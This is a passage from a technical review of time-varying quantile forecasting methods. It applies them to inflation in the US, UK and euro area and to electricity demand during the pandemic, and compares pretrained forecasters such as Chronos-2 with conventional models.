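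Before this quarter, the filter's estimate of the quantile was 4, with a variance of 0.25. A random-walk step with variance 0.05 raises the variance to 0.30. The filter then moves the estimate 0.30/(0.30 + 0.40), or 43%, of the way to the artificial observation. The new estimate is 4.77, with a variance of 0.17. If inflation had been 3% instead, the artificial observation would have been 3.8 and the estimate would have fallen to 3.91.

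The rise is nine times the fall, the same ratio as the two weights in the pinball loss at τ = 0.9. The ratios match because the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the quantile, averaged over z_t, is τ/σ when the outcome is above the quantile and −(1 − τ)/σ when it is below, regardless of distance. The normal calculations therefore reproduce the pinball loss.

The forward pass uses only the data up to each date. To draw a complete path, the sampler draws the last coefficient from its filtered distribution, then works backwards, combining each filtered estimate with the value just drawn for the following date. If the draw for the next quarter is 5, the draw for this quarter comes from a normal distribution with mean 4.95 and variance 0.04. The sampler then updates the step variances, the z_t and the scale, and begins the next cycle.

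### More coefficients than observations

Korobilis, Landau and colleagues (2021), in *The time-varying evolution of inflation risks*, use the same mixture but replace the filter with one large regression. Each coefficient equals its initial value plus all the changes since. In the third quarter, for example,

y₃ = x₃′β₁ + x₃′Δβ₂ + x₃′Δβ₃ + ε₃,

where Δβ₂ and Δβ₃ are the changes in the second and third quarters. With T dates and p predictors, the regression has T observations and Tp coefficients. For 120 quarters of data, a model with a constant, two past inflation rates and one financial indicator has 480 coefficients at each quantile level.

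Drawing that many coefficients directly takes computing time roughly proportional to the cube of their number. Korobilis and colleagues use an algorithm whose computing time depends mainly on the number of observations. Here it needs about a sixteenth of the operations, which saves a lot of time for a forecaster who repeats the estimation every quarter at 19 quantile levels.

The regression form also shows that the data can't determine the coefficients alone. The prior has to supply the missing information, usually by pulling most of the changes towards zero (shrinkage). Korobilis and colleagues use the horseshoe prior, under which the i-th change is normal with mean zero and variance λ²ψ_i², where λ is shared by all changes and ψ_i is specific to the i-th. Both factors have half-Cauchy distributions with a median of 1 and very long tails. The chance of a value above 10 is about 6%, and the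 chance of one above 100 is about 0.6%.

Suppose the data suggest a change of 1, with a noise variance of 1, and λ is 0.1. The estimated change is λ²ψ_i²/(1 + λ²ψ_i²). This is about 0.01 when ψ_i is 1, which removes nearly all of the change, and about 0.99 when ψ_i is 100, which keeps nearly all of it. A single variance for all the changes can't do both, because if it is small enough to suppress noise, the model will spread a sudden break over many quarters.

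Shrinkage matters most in the tails. Korobilis and colleagues argue that even a quantile regression with constant coefficients needs shrinkage there, because an extreme quantile depends on a small part of the sample.

Pfarrhofer compares three priors. One uses the same step variance for every quarter, another is a horseshoe in which each quarter has its own variance, and the third is a "dynamic" horseshoe in which large steps in one quarter make large steps more likely in the next. With the dynamic horseshoe, the estimated median of UK inflation drops abruptly around 1980 and 1992 but hardly moves between 1981 and 1990 or after 1995.

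The choice of prior made little difference to Pfarrhofer's forecasts, perhaps because the model has only one coefficient per date. Models with many predictors can overfit more easily. *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2022) estimates a regression for mean US inflation with 18 predictors and finds that stronger shrinkage dampens spurious movements in the coefficients. The fitted values then follow actual inflation less closely, and the model attributes more of the variation to noise.

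### The United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area

Pfarrhofer's forecasting model has no predictors except a constant, so each quantile of inflation follows its own random walk. The benchmark is a well-known model by James Stock and Mark Watson, in which mean inflation follows a random walk and the variance of the noise changes over time. A second comparison model also lets this variance affect the level of inflation. In the benchmark and the second model, the quantiles come from a normal distribution around the mean.

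The data are quarterly and end in 2020. They start in 1948 for the US, 1960 for the UK and 1990 for the euro area. Pfarrhofer fitted each model to the first 50 quarters, forecast up to 12 quarters ahead, then added a quarter and repeated. The table shows each model's CRPS relative to the benchmark's, so values below 1 are improvements. The last two columns use weights that emphasise one tail. The quantile models have the dynamic horseshoe prior and no correction for crossing.

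| Economy | Model | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 12 quarters | Lower tail, 12 quarters | Upper tail, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Variance affects level | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| | Quantile, fixed scale | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Quantile, varying scale | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| UK | Variance affects level | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
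| | Quantile, fixed scale | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| | Quantile, varying scale | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Euro area | Variance affects level | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| | Quantile, fixed scale | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| | Quantile, varying scale | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Modelling the quantiles directly did not improve forecasts for the next quarter, and the version with a varying scale was clearly worse in the US and the euro area. At 12 quarters ahead, that version was the best of the four in both economies. The differences in pinball loss were even larger at individual quantiles. At 12 quarters, the varying-scale version's loss for the 5% quantile was 42% below the benchmark in the euro area and 26% below in the US, but its loss for the 95% quantile of next quarter's US inflation was 28% above the benchmark.

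A varying scale gives turbulent periods less influence, as in the energy-price models of Iacopini and colleagues. This makes the quantiles smoother, which Pfarrhofer thinks is a disadvantage at short horizons and an advantage at long ones.

How the two kinds of model forecast several quarters ahead probably matters too. The expected value of a random walk at any future date is its current value, so the quantile model's forecast should be the same one quarter and three years ahead. The benchmark's distribution widens with the horizon because its mean may wander. If the mean moves with a standard deviation of 0.3 points a quarter and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the distribution is nearly 40% wider at 12 quarters than at one. If inflation followed such a process, this widening would be correct and the quantile forecasts would be too narrow. Since the quantile forecasts scored better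 in two of the three economies, inflation there probably wandered less than a random walk implies.

Some of the gain may therefore come from a weakness of the benchmark rather than from modelling the quantiles. A quantile from a rolling window, which doesn't widen with the horizon either, would have been a useful second benchmark. Pfarrhofer plots such quantiles but leaves them out of the forecast comparison.

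The study also tries 18 versions of the quantile model and reports no significance tests, so the best version at each horizon looks better partly because it was chosen from so many. The CRPS favours the varying scale in the US and the euro area, but the logarithmic score usually favours the fixed one.

### Simulations with known coefficients

The true coefficients are unknown in actual inflation data, so Korobilis and colleagues also simulated 500 series of 200 observations with two drifting coefficients, one of which became zero after the first third of the sample. They compared their quantile model with a mean regression that had drifting coefficients, changing volatility and normal errors. The table shows the mean squared deviation of the estimated coefficients from the true ones, with the range across seven quantile levels for the quantile model.

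| Distribution of the errors | Mean model | Quantile model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Outliers | 0.01 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Sharply peaked | 0.04 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Two peaks | 0.10 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Two peaks, further apart | 0.21 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Skewed | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Two peaks, skewed | 0.45 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Three peaks | 1.03 | 0.06–0.09 |

As expected, the mean model performs better when the errors are normal. Korobilis and colleagues conclude that the quantile model performs better when they are not, but the two perform about equally when the error distribution has outliers or a sharp peak.

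The mean model's error is ten times as large for the error distribution with three peaks as for the first one with two, which is hard to explain. The accuracy of a mean regression depends mainly on the variance of the errors, and the two variances are similar, at 1.63 and 1.44. The volatility model or the prior may be responsible, so the result is weak evidence against mean regressions in general.

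The simulation also gives each predictor the same effect at every quantile level, so it tests how well the method handles unusual errors but not whether it can detect coefficients that differ between the tails.

### Core inflation in the euro area

Korobilis and colleagues applied the model to euro-area core inflation, which excludes energy and food, from 1990 to 2019. They fitted each model to the first half of the data, then forecast 4 and 12 quarters ahead, updating the estimates as they went. The benchmark is a constant-coefficient autoregression, which predicts inflation from its two latest values.

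The table shows the pinball loss relative to this benchmark. The bottom two rows are averages over 19 models, each with a different financial indicator, such as credit growth or house prices.

| Model | 5% quantile, 4 quarters | 95% quantile, 4 quarters | 5% quantile, 12 quarters | 95% quantile, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile autoregression, varying coefficients | 0.988 | 0.839 | 1.144 | 0.852 |
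| Quantile model, varying intercept only | 1.025 | 0.853 | 1.235 | 0.826 |
| Mean autoregression, varying coefficients and volatility | 1.496 | 0.896 | 2.423 | 0.752 |
| Mean model, varying intercept and volatility | 1.654 | 0.914 | 2.412 | 0.691 |
| Quantile autoregression with indicator, constant coefficients | 1.440 | 0.921 | 2.161 | 0.892 |
| Quantile autoregression with indicator, varying coefficients | 1.023 | 0.843 | 1.163 | 0.895 |

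The quantile autoregression with varying coefficients reduced the loss for the 95% quantile by about 15% at both horizons. In the lower tail, it barely beat the benchmark at four quarters and was 14% worse at twelve. The models with changing volatility did far worse in the lower tail but best in the upper tail twelve quarters ahead.

The bottom two rows isolate the effect of letting the coefficients vary. This lowered the average loss for the 5% quantile by 29% four quarters ahead and 46% twelve quarters ahead, but the simple autoregression was still slightly better. Constant quantile coefficients were evidently a poor starting point. The first fit estimated four coefficients from about 60 quarters, only three of which could lie below the 5% quantile. Letting the coefficients vary, with strong shrinkage, mostly fixed this problem.

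Random-walk coefficients did not improve every forecast. In models based on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to spare capacity in the economy and to expected inflation, they lowered the relative loss for the 5% quantile from 2.383 to 1.129 four quarters ahead but raised it from 3.356 to 3.652 twelve quarters ahead.

Adding a financial indicator did not improve the varying-coefficient autoregression on average either. Some indicators did better, and loans to the private sector lowered the relative loss for the 95% quantile four quarters ahead to 0.767. But Korobilis and colleagues compared 160 models, and the test half of the sample should contain only about three outcomes beyond each outer quantile, so some models were bound to do well by chance.

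The June 2021 draft omits τ from the quantile score, defining it as the outcome minus the forecast when the outcome is below the forecast, and zero otherwise. Raising the forecast could never make this score worse, so the formula is presumably a misprint for the pinball loss.

Korobilis and colleagues found that a varying scale consistently made their euro-area forecasts worse, which they blame on the short sample. But a varying scale was essential to Pfarrhofer's gains in the same economy. This may be because Pfarrhofer forecast headline inflation, which includes volatile energy and food prices, but neither study tests this explanation.

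### Misleading posterior intervals

The asymmetric Laplace distribution is only a working assumption, as it was for De Rossi and Harvey. But the posterior intervals depend on it, and Pfarrhofer notes that they are not valid as ordinary confidence intervals.

A calculation for a constant quantile shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the outcomes are n independent standard normal draws and the prior is flat. The fitted scale σ is the average pinball loss, which for this distribution equals the density f at the quantile. The posterior variance is therefore approximately σ/(nf) = 1/n at every quantile level. The correct variance, from the formula in the first section, is τ(1 − τ)/(nf²).

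| Quantile level | Posterior standard deviation, n = 100 | Correct standard error | Actual coverage of a 90% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 34% |

These are large-sample approximations, but they show that the intervals are least reliable where the method is most often used.

Pfarrhofer considers the problem irrelevant because the forecasts use only point estimates of the quantiles. This is right for constant coefficients and a flat prior, since the most likely value still minimises the pinball loss. It is less clear for random-walk coefficients, because their path depends on the step variance relative to σ, and the sampler estimates both from the same artificial likelihood. If that likelihood overstates the information in the data, the tail quantiles may move too freely. De Rossi and Harvey's cross-validation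 avoids this risk, although it had difficulties in the tails.

Fitting the levels separately also allows the quantiles to cross. Pfarrhofer corrects this afterwards with a weighted average that uses neighbouring levels, and finds that the correction hardly affects accuracy. Schröder (2024), in *Mixing it up*, objects more generally that a grid of separate regressions only approximates the distribution, especially if a forecaster then fits a standard shape to it. Schröder instead estimates the whole distribution as a mixture of normal distributions, with weights that depend on economic conditions. The mixture's quantiles can't cross, and it can have several peaks.

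### The inflation surge of 2021–22

Pfarrhofer's data end in 2020 and the data used by Korobilis and colleagues end in 2019, so neither study covers the highest inflation in decades. Both evaluate euro-area forecasts mainly on years of low inflation, when the upper tail was easier to predict.

The model's structure suggests that a single extreme quarter would have had limited influence, as in the adaptive formula for stock returns. A run of high quarters could have produced a large jump under the horseshoe prior, but only after those quarters had occurred. The return could have been slow because, at the 95% level, one quarter above the quantile counts as much as 19 quarters below it, which is nearly five years of data. Whether the forecasts would have stayed too high for that long depends on the prior, which also allows a large downward step.

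Later studies include part of the surge but don't settle the question. *Monitoring multicountry macroeconomic risk* (2023) fits a model with separate quantile coefficients to data up to December 2021 and compares its forecasts for individual countries with January 2022 outcomes. The forecast distributions look more plausible in hindsight than the nearly symmetric ones from a mean-based model, but a single month is a weak test.

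*Density forecast transformations* (2024) forecasts US inflation up to 12 months ahead, with the last forecasts made in December 2021. It re-estimates its quantile regressions on 15-year rolling windows, so its coefficients change without following a random walk. The windows for the last forecasts began around 2007, and no year in them before 2021 had comparable inflation.

Schröder uses US data up to the third quarter of 2022 and attributes the rise in inflation risk mainly to commodity prices and the economic recovery. A model with only a moving intercept could not have used either as a warning. Pal (2026), in *Inflation Dynamics Beyond the Mean*, estimates a Phillips curve for each quantile, with slopes that respond to the latest forecast errors. The slopes differ between quantiles and change over time. The curve sometimes flattens, particularly in the lower tail, and did so after the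 pandemic. These results support letting the coefficients on predictors move as well as the intercept, but they don't show that doing so would have improved forecasts made in 2021.

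## Updating electricity-demand quantiles after each error

Electricity demand allows a kind of test that the inflation studies lacked, because the pandemic changed demand abruptly in 2020 and forecasters received new observations every half-hour or every day instead of every quarter. De Vilmarest and colleagues used this period to compare fixed coefficients with coefficients that change after each observation.

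One of their data sets covers 14 British regions at half-hourly intervals from 2014 to 2021. The outcome is net demand, meaning consumption minus local wind and solar output, which is often negative in north Scotland. They fitted their models to data through 2018 and tested them on 2019 to 2021, updating them each midnight with data up to 24 hours old. The other data set covers daily demand in seven US cities, including Boston and Los Angeles. There they tested the models on 2020 and 2021, with no delay in the data.

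### A mean model and its errors

The mean model adds up one effect per predictor, such as a curve for temperature and another for the time of year. De Vilmarest and colleagues fit these effects once and freeze them. They then give each effect a weight that can change:

mean forecast = θ_t′f(x_t),

where f(x_t) contains the values of the effects and θ_t their weights. The weights follow a random walk, and the Kalman filter updates them as in the inflation models. If lockdown makes weekdays resemble weekends, the filter can shrink the weight on the weekday effect. But one weight scales a whole curve, so it can't move the morning peak an hour later.

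Quantile regressions then describe the errors of the mean forecast. With e_t for the error, the model is

Q_τ(e_t) = z_t′β_t(τ),

and adding this to the mean forecast gives the quantile of demand. For Britain, the predictors z_t include the mean forecast and its square, wind speed, temperature, and separate constants for each half-hour of the day and each day of the week.

De Vilmarest and colleagues update β_t with online gradient descent, which makes a single pass through the data. This requires much less computation than the inflation models, which needed thousands of sampling cycles to make the Kalman filter work for quantiles.

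### One gradient step

As in the score-driven models of stock returns, each step moves the coefficients in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. For the pinball loss ρ_τ(e − z′β), this gives

β_{t+1} = β_t + αz_t(τ − 1{e_t ≤ z_t′β_t}),

where α is the step size. If z_t contains only a constant, the formula is the adaptive CAViaR recursion for stock returns without its smoothing. With predictors, the quantile can move by different amounts in different conditions.

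In this example, τ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and z = (1, 2), where the 1 is the constant and the 2 might mean that the wind is two standard deviations stronger than average. If the coefficients start at (1, 0.5), the forecast 0.9-quantile of the error is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

| Error | New coefficients | Quantile when z = (1, 2) | Quantile when z = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (1.00, 0.50) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
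| 3 | (1.09, 0.68) | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| 1 | (0.99, 0.48) | 1.95 | 0.51 |

The update raises the forecast for equally windy conditions by 0.45 when demand is above the forecast quantile, and lowers it by 0.05 when demand is below.

The last column shows that a large error in strong wind has the side effect of lowering the forecast for calm conditions, because the slope on wind rises more than the constant. If errors in calm conditions then exceed their quantile too often, later steps will correct this.

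### How large a step?

For a model with only a constant, we can calculate how the step size α affects the forecast. When the forecast is a small distance d from the true quantile, the expected step is about αfd towards it, where f is the density of the outcome at the quantile. An initial error therefore halves after about ln 2/(αf) steps. The random steps also make the forecast fluctuate around the true quantile, with a standard deviation of about √(ατ(1 − τ)/(2f)), where τ is the quantile level. The table shows the halving time and the standard deviation for the 0.9-quantile of a standard normal outcome.

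| Step size | Steps to halve an error | With half-hourly data | With daily data | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 20 hours | 6 weeks | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 395 | 8 days | 13 months | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 3,950 | 12 weeks | 11 years | 0.02 |

This is the same trade-off as with the length of a rolling window. A step size of 0.1 gives about the same sampling error as a window of 114 observations, and a step size of 0.01 about the same as a window of 1,140. The right step size also depends on the outcome's units. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, a step size of 0.1 works like a step size of 0.001 in the table.

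The fluctuation disappears if the steps shrink over time. Zhan (2026), in *Online Quantile Regression for Nonparametric Additive Models*, analyses steps of size A/t, where t is the number of observations so far and A is a sufficiently large constant. The quantile is a sum of smooth curves, one for each predictor, and the algorithm adds more flexible terms to the curves as data accumulate. It doesn't store old data, yet Zhan proves that its mean squared error falls at the fastest rate any method can guarantee. For curves with two derivatives the rate is t^(−4/5), so ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about six.

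However, the proof assumes independent observations from a distribution that never changes. With half-hourly data and steps of A/t, the steps add up to 0.69A in the second year but only 0.11A in the tenth, so the coefficients would hardly adjust to a lockdown that year. De Vilmarest and colleagues therefore keep each step size constant and accept some fluctuation in the coefficients.

### Combining several step sizes

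They also avoid choosing a single step size. At each quantile level, they run nine versions of the algorithm, with step sizes from 10⁻⁸ to 1, and combine the forecasts in a weighted average. The weights change over time based on past performance.

The table shows the results of updating only the quantile regressions and leaving the mean model fixed. The score is the CRPS, approximated from the quantiles and divided by the average absolute deviation of demand from its mean. A forecaster who always predicted the mean demand of the test period, with no uncertainty, would score 1.

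| Step size | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | Cities 2020 | Cities 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | – | – | 0.232 | 0.157 |
| 0.001 | 0.270 | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.221 | 0.218 | 0.109 | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.612 | 1.75 |
| Weighted combination | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.097 |

In the cities, the best single step size was 0.01 in 2020 but 0.001 in 2021. Large steps were probably useful just after the break and harmful once demand had settled. A step size tuned on 2020 would have scored 0.196 in 2021, twice the combination's score. The combination also beat every fixed step size in the table.

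The simplest way to set such weights is to make them proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is a version's total loss so far and η sets how quickly the weights respond to losses. With η = 0.5, two versions with total losses of 20 and 24 would have weights of 88% and 12%. But this method tends to move all the weight to the best version, so the combination can do little better than that version. De Vilmarest and colleagues use a refinement called Bernstein online aggregation.

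It judges each version by whether more weight on it would have improved the combined forecast. If the combined forecast is c, version k forecasts x_k and the outcome is y, the gain of version k is

r_k = (τ − 1{y < c})(x_k − c).

Suppose one version always forecasts 4 and another always forecasts 12, when the true 0.9-quantile is 8. Each outcome above the combined forecast moves weight to the higher version, and each outcome below it moves about a ninth as much to the lower one. These shifts cancel out on average when one outcome in ten exceeds the combined forecast. This happens when the two weights are equal, giving the correct forecast of 8 even though each version is off by 4.

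The other refinement penalises erratic performance. In the basic form of the method, the weights are proportional to exp(ηR_k − η²V_k), where R_k is the sum of the gains and V_k the sum of their squares. With η = 0.1, if two versions each have total gains of 4 but their squared gains sum to 10 and 40, the steadier one gets 35% more weight. The full method also sets a separate η for each version from its past gains, so the forecaster doesn't have to tune η either.

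### Weights across the distribution

Since de Vilmarest and colleagues run the aggregation separately at each quantile level, a step size can have a large weight in the tails and a small one at the median. Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, develop this idea for combining any set of probabilistic forecasts. With K forecasters, the combined quantile is

Q_t(τ) = w_{t,1}(τ)Q_{t,1}(τ) + … + w_{t,K}(τ)Q_{t,K}(τ),

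where the weights depend on both the date and the quantile level.

Suppose forecaster A has an average pinball loss of 0.30 at the median and 0.12 at the 0.95 level, while B has 0.34 and 0.08. Both total 0.42, but using A for the median and B for the upper quantile reduces the total to 0.38. Berrisch and Ziel prove that the best weights chosen separately for each level never give a higher expected CRPS than the best weights shared across levels, and that they give a lower one unless they are the same at every level.

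That result applies to the best possible weights, but forecasters have to estimate them. With 99 quantile levels there are 99 sets of weights, and few outcomes help to estimate those in the tails. Berrisch and Ziel therefore smooth the weights across levels after each update, so that neighbouring levels have similar weights.

Combining forecasts with weights that vary across quantile levels can make the combined quantiles cross even when no individual forecaster's quantiles do. If A forecasts 10 and 11 at the 0.8 and 0.9 levels and B forecasts 6 and 7, putting all the weight on A at 0.8 and on B at 0.9 gives 10 and 7. Berrisch and Ziel therefore recommend always sorting the combined quantiles.

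They also prove that, apart from a very slowly growing factor, the average excess loss of the estimated weights over the best fixed mixture of forecasters shrinks at least as fast as √(log K/t). The excess over the best single forecaster shrinks as log K/t if the density of the outcome stays above some positive number. Adding candidates therefore raises these bounds only slightly, since doubling the number of step sizes from nine to 18 raises log K from 2.2 to 2.9.

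The condition on the density is needed because the pinball loss consists of two straight lines. The expected loss has slope F(q) − τ, as shown in the first section, so its curvature is the density. Where the density is almost zero, the expected loss is almost the same for a good forecast and a slightly worse one. Zhan's proof needs a similar condition, and both conditions are least realistic in the far tails.

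Later work applied the method to electricity prices. *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023) used Bernstein online aggregation with smoothed weights, and *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) let the weights also differ between the components of a joint forecast.

### Britain and the cities compared

De Vilmarest and colleagues tested each part of their model with and without updating. The table uses the same normalised score as before. The updated quantile regressions all use the weighted combination of step sizes.

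| Mean model | Quantiles of the errors | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | Cities 2020 | Cities 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed regression | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
| Updated | Fixed regression | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Updated | Normal distribution | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| Fixed | Updated regression | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
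| Updated | Updated regression | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Updating both the mean model and the quantile regressions was best in every year. In Britain in 2021, however, updating either one alone achieved about 97% of the total improvement. The quantile regressions can compensate for a fixed mean model because they have their own constants for each half-hour, which let them follow a change in the daily pattern.

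In the cities in 2021, updating the quantile regressions alone achieved 99% of the improvement, while updating the mean alone achieved only a third of it. De Vilmarest and colleagues suggest that the pandemic affected daily life more in big cities, and they also found a larger gain for London than for other British regions.

Changes in the spread of the errors can't be the whole explanation. A normal distribution around the updated mean scored 0.123 in the cities in 2021, less than a third of the score with fixed quantile regressions. Its noise variance was fixed, so its total variance changed only with the Kalman filter's uncertainty about the weights. If changes in spread had been the main problem, this distribution should have scored poorly too. The updated mean was also accurate, with a lower squared error than a mean model refitted every day.

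The fixed quantile regressions seem to have been the problem. For the cities, their predictors include every effect from the mean model, including a long-term trend. By 2021 the trend had moved well beyond the range of the training data, so a fixed coefficient on it could push the quantiles further from the truth each month. The British regressions contain no trend. The city predictors also include the mean forecast, which is roughly the sum of the other effects, so the coefficients are hard to estimate separately. Daily data also provide far fewer observations than half-hourly data. A simpler fixed regression might have done much better.

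Updating the quantiles reduced the cities' score by 24% in 2021 relative to the normal distribution, compared with 6% in Britain. Updating therefore helped more in the cities, but by much less than the drop from 0.391 to 0.094 suggests.

The fixed models are also an easy benchmark, since few forecasters would use a 2018 model unchanged in 2021. In the study's mean forecasts for Britain in 2021, the root mean squared error, divided by the standard deviation of demand, was 0.635 for the fixed model, 0.387 for a model refitted every year, 0.377 for one refitted every day, and 0.332 for the Kalman filter. Yearly refitting therefore achieved about four fifths of the Kalman filter's improvement over the fixed model.

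The daily refit still gives data from 2014 as much weight as data from last week. A Kalman filter that assumes constant coefficients does the same, and its error was almost identical, at 0.380. The rest of the gain therefore came from discounting old data, not from updating more often. No similar comparison exists for the quantiles, so it is unknown how well refitted quantile regressions would have done.

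### When a fixed model of the spread is enough

French data support the idea that a well-chosen model of the errors can stay fixed. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, forecast national demand a day ahead with an updated mean and normally distributed errors. The errors' standard deviation depends on predictors such as temperature, holidays and the time of year, with fixed coefficients. The forecasts were well calibrated. Using these predictors instead of the Kalman filter's own variance lowered the CRPS only from 285 to 281 megawatts, but cut the pinball loss by 14% at the 1% level and 11% at the 99% level.

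They also ran the mean model with three different weather forecasts. When the three demand forecasts differ, demand is harder to predict, so the size of their differences helps predict the spread. Averaging the forecasts and including this predictor lowered the loss at the 1% and 99% levels by 21% and 17%, compared with the Kalman filter's distribution for a single weather forecast. Changing the weights in that average over time can only help if the best combination changes, and here it hardly helped. The root mean squared error was 1,090 megawatts in 2023 and 958 in 2024 with Bernstein online aggregation, against 1,097 and 957 with equal weights.

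Updating can make a good forecast slightly worse. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) applied an online correction to the intervals of two models. The first, a gradient-boosting model, had learned mostly from data from before the data centre's workload rose. Its 90% intervals contained 63% to 82% of outcomes in three forecasting tasks, and the correction raised this to 87% to 88%. The second, a neural network, already followed changes in the workload. The correction changed its coverage by less than one percentage point, but widened its 24-hour-ahead intervals from 10.9 to 12.6 kilowatts and raised the CRPS by 5%.

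### Doing without data on installed capacity

Net demand depends on how many solar panels and wind turbines a region has, and this information is hard to obtain. De Vilmarest and colleagues removed the capacity figures from their British models and repeated the test on 2019 alone to exclude the pandemic. With fixed coefficients, the mean forecast's error and the CRPS both rose by more than 10%. With an updated mean, the error fell by 0.4% and the CRPS by 0.02%.

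The weather's effect on net demand grows in proportion to installed capacity. If a region has 1,000 megawatts of solar panels and the sun is strong enough for half their full output, net demand falls by 500 megawatts. When capacity grows to 1,100 megawatts, the same sunshine lowers net demand by 550 megawatts. A model that includes sunshine but not capacity as an input then needs a coefficient 10% larger, which the Kalman filter can estimate from the forecast errors.

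This works because capacity grows little from one observation to the next. If a large solar farm opened overnight, the forecasts would be too high on sunny days until the weight adjusted, and a forecaster with the capacity figures could avoid those errors. The weights also don't show whether net demand responds more strongly to sunshine because there are more solar panels or for some other reason, but this doesn't affect the forecast as long as the relation persists.

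### Pretrained forecasters

Chronos-2 and other pretrained neural networks also produce quantile forecasts of demand. Like TabPFN in the price forecasts, they respond to a change only through the recent data in their input.

*Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) compares three such models with conventional ones on 200 German low-voltage feeders, the local lines that each supply a few dozen homes and businesses. The forecasts cover the next four days at 15-minute intervals. The table shows medians across the feeders for some of the models. The loss is the average pinball loss at the 0.05 and 0.95 levels. Width and coverage refer to the interval between these two quantiles, which should contain 90% of outcomes.

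| Forecaster | Pretrained | Loss (kW) | Width (kW) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 0.555 | 16.3 | 89.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | Yes | 0.577 | 18.9 | 92.7% |
| Gradient boosting with recent demand | No | 0.622 | 13.7 | 80.9% |
| Small neural network | No | 0.724 | 22.8 | 92.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | Yes | 0.875 | 8.7 | 62.1% |
| Same weekday in the last four weeks | No | 1.083 | 11.6 | 58.1% |

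Chronos-2 had the lowest loss and almost exactly the right coverage without any training on the feeders. The data appeared after the pretrained models did, so the models can't have been trained on them. But pretraining doesn't guarantee calibration. Chronos-Bolt, from the same family, had a lower mean absolute error than the gradient-boosting model, but its intervals were far too narrow. The last method in the table has low coverage because it uses the lowest and highest of four past values as its quantiles, and a fifth value from the same distribution falls between them only 60% of the time.

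The test favours models that use weather well, because Kaas and colleagues supplied weather forecasts made one to three hours ahead for a four-day demand forecast. Without weather data, Chronos-2's loss rose to 0.619, about the same as gradient boosting's loss with weather data. Kaas and colleagues trained the conventional models, except the weekday method, on one year and kept them fixed for the next, so the study doesn't show how Chronos-2 compares with quantile regressions updated after each error.

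Other comparisons measure only the errors of single-value forecasts. In *FETS Benchmark* (2026), Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues tested models on 54 energy data sets and found a median error of 0.472 for Chronos-2, against 0.611 for gradient boosting tuned to each data set. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026), Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang found that Chronos-2's advantage depends on accurate predictors. In New England, Chronos-2 with additional training on local data had an average error of 230 megawatts when given the exact future weather, compared with 264 for a conventional neural network. When they added noise to the weather data, about as large as the errors of a simple time-series forecast, its error was 337, against 301 for the neural network.

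The measured improvement also depends on the benchmark. ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, compared week-ahead forecasts from Chronos-Bolt with simple rules that repeat past demand. The median improvement was 17.3% over repeating last week's demand, but only 11.9% over a rule chosen using earlier data.

In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) report a less favourable result from Texas. Without local training, five older pretrained models had average errors of 8% to 12% of peak demand. After training on a full year of local data, the errors were about 3%, slightly below those of similar networks trained from scratch. The models generally received a history twice as long as the forecast horizon. For day-ahead forecasts this is two days, too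 short to show the difference between weekdays and weekends, so the test probably understates how well the models can forecast without local training.

Even good pretrained models can have systematic errors in the tails. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested both models on heat demand in Munich and Flensburg. Chronos-2 had the lower CRPS in both cities, but too many outcomes fell in the highest bin of its PIT histogram, so its upper quantiles were too low. Quantile regressions on the model's errors, updated after each observation, might correct this, but none of these comparisons included them.

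## Correcting the coverage of US COVID-19 death forecasts

The quantile regressions for electricity demand had many coefficients to update. A forecaster can also correct a quantile by adding a single offset and updating it after every outcome. This helps when someone else made the original forecast and its model can't be refitted. That was the case for the official US forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, because they combined the work of dozens of teams.

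### The Forecast Hub

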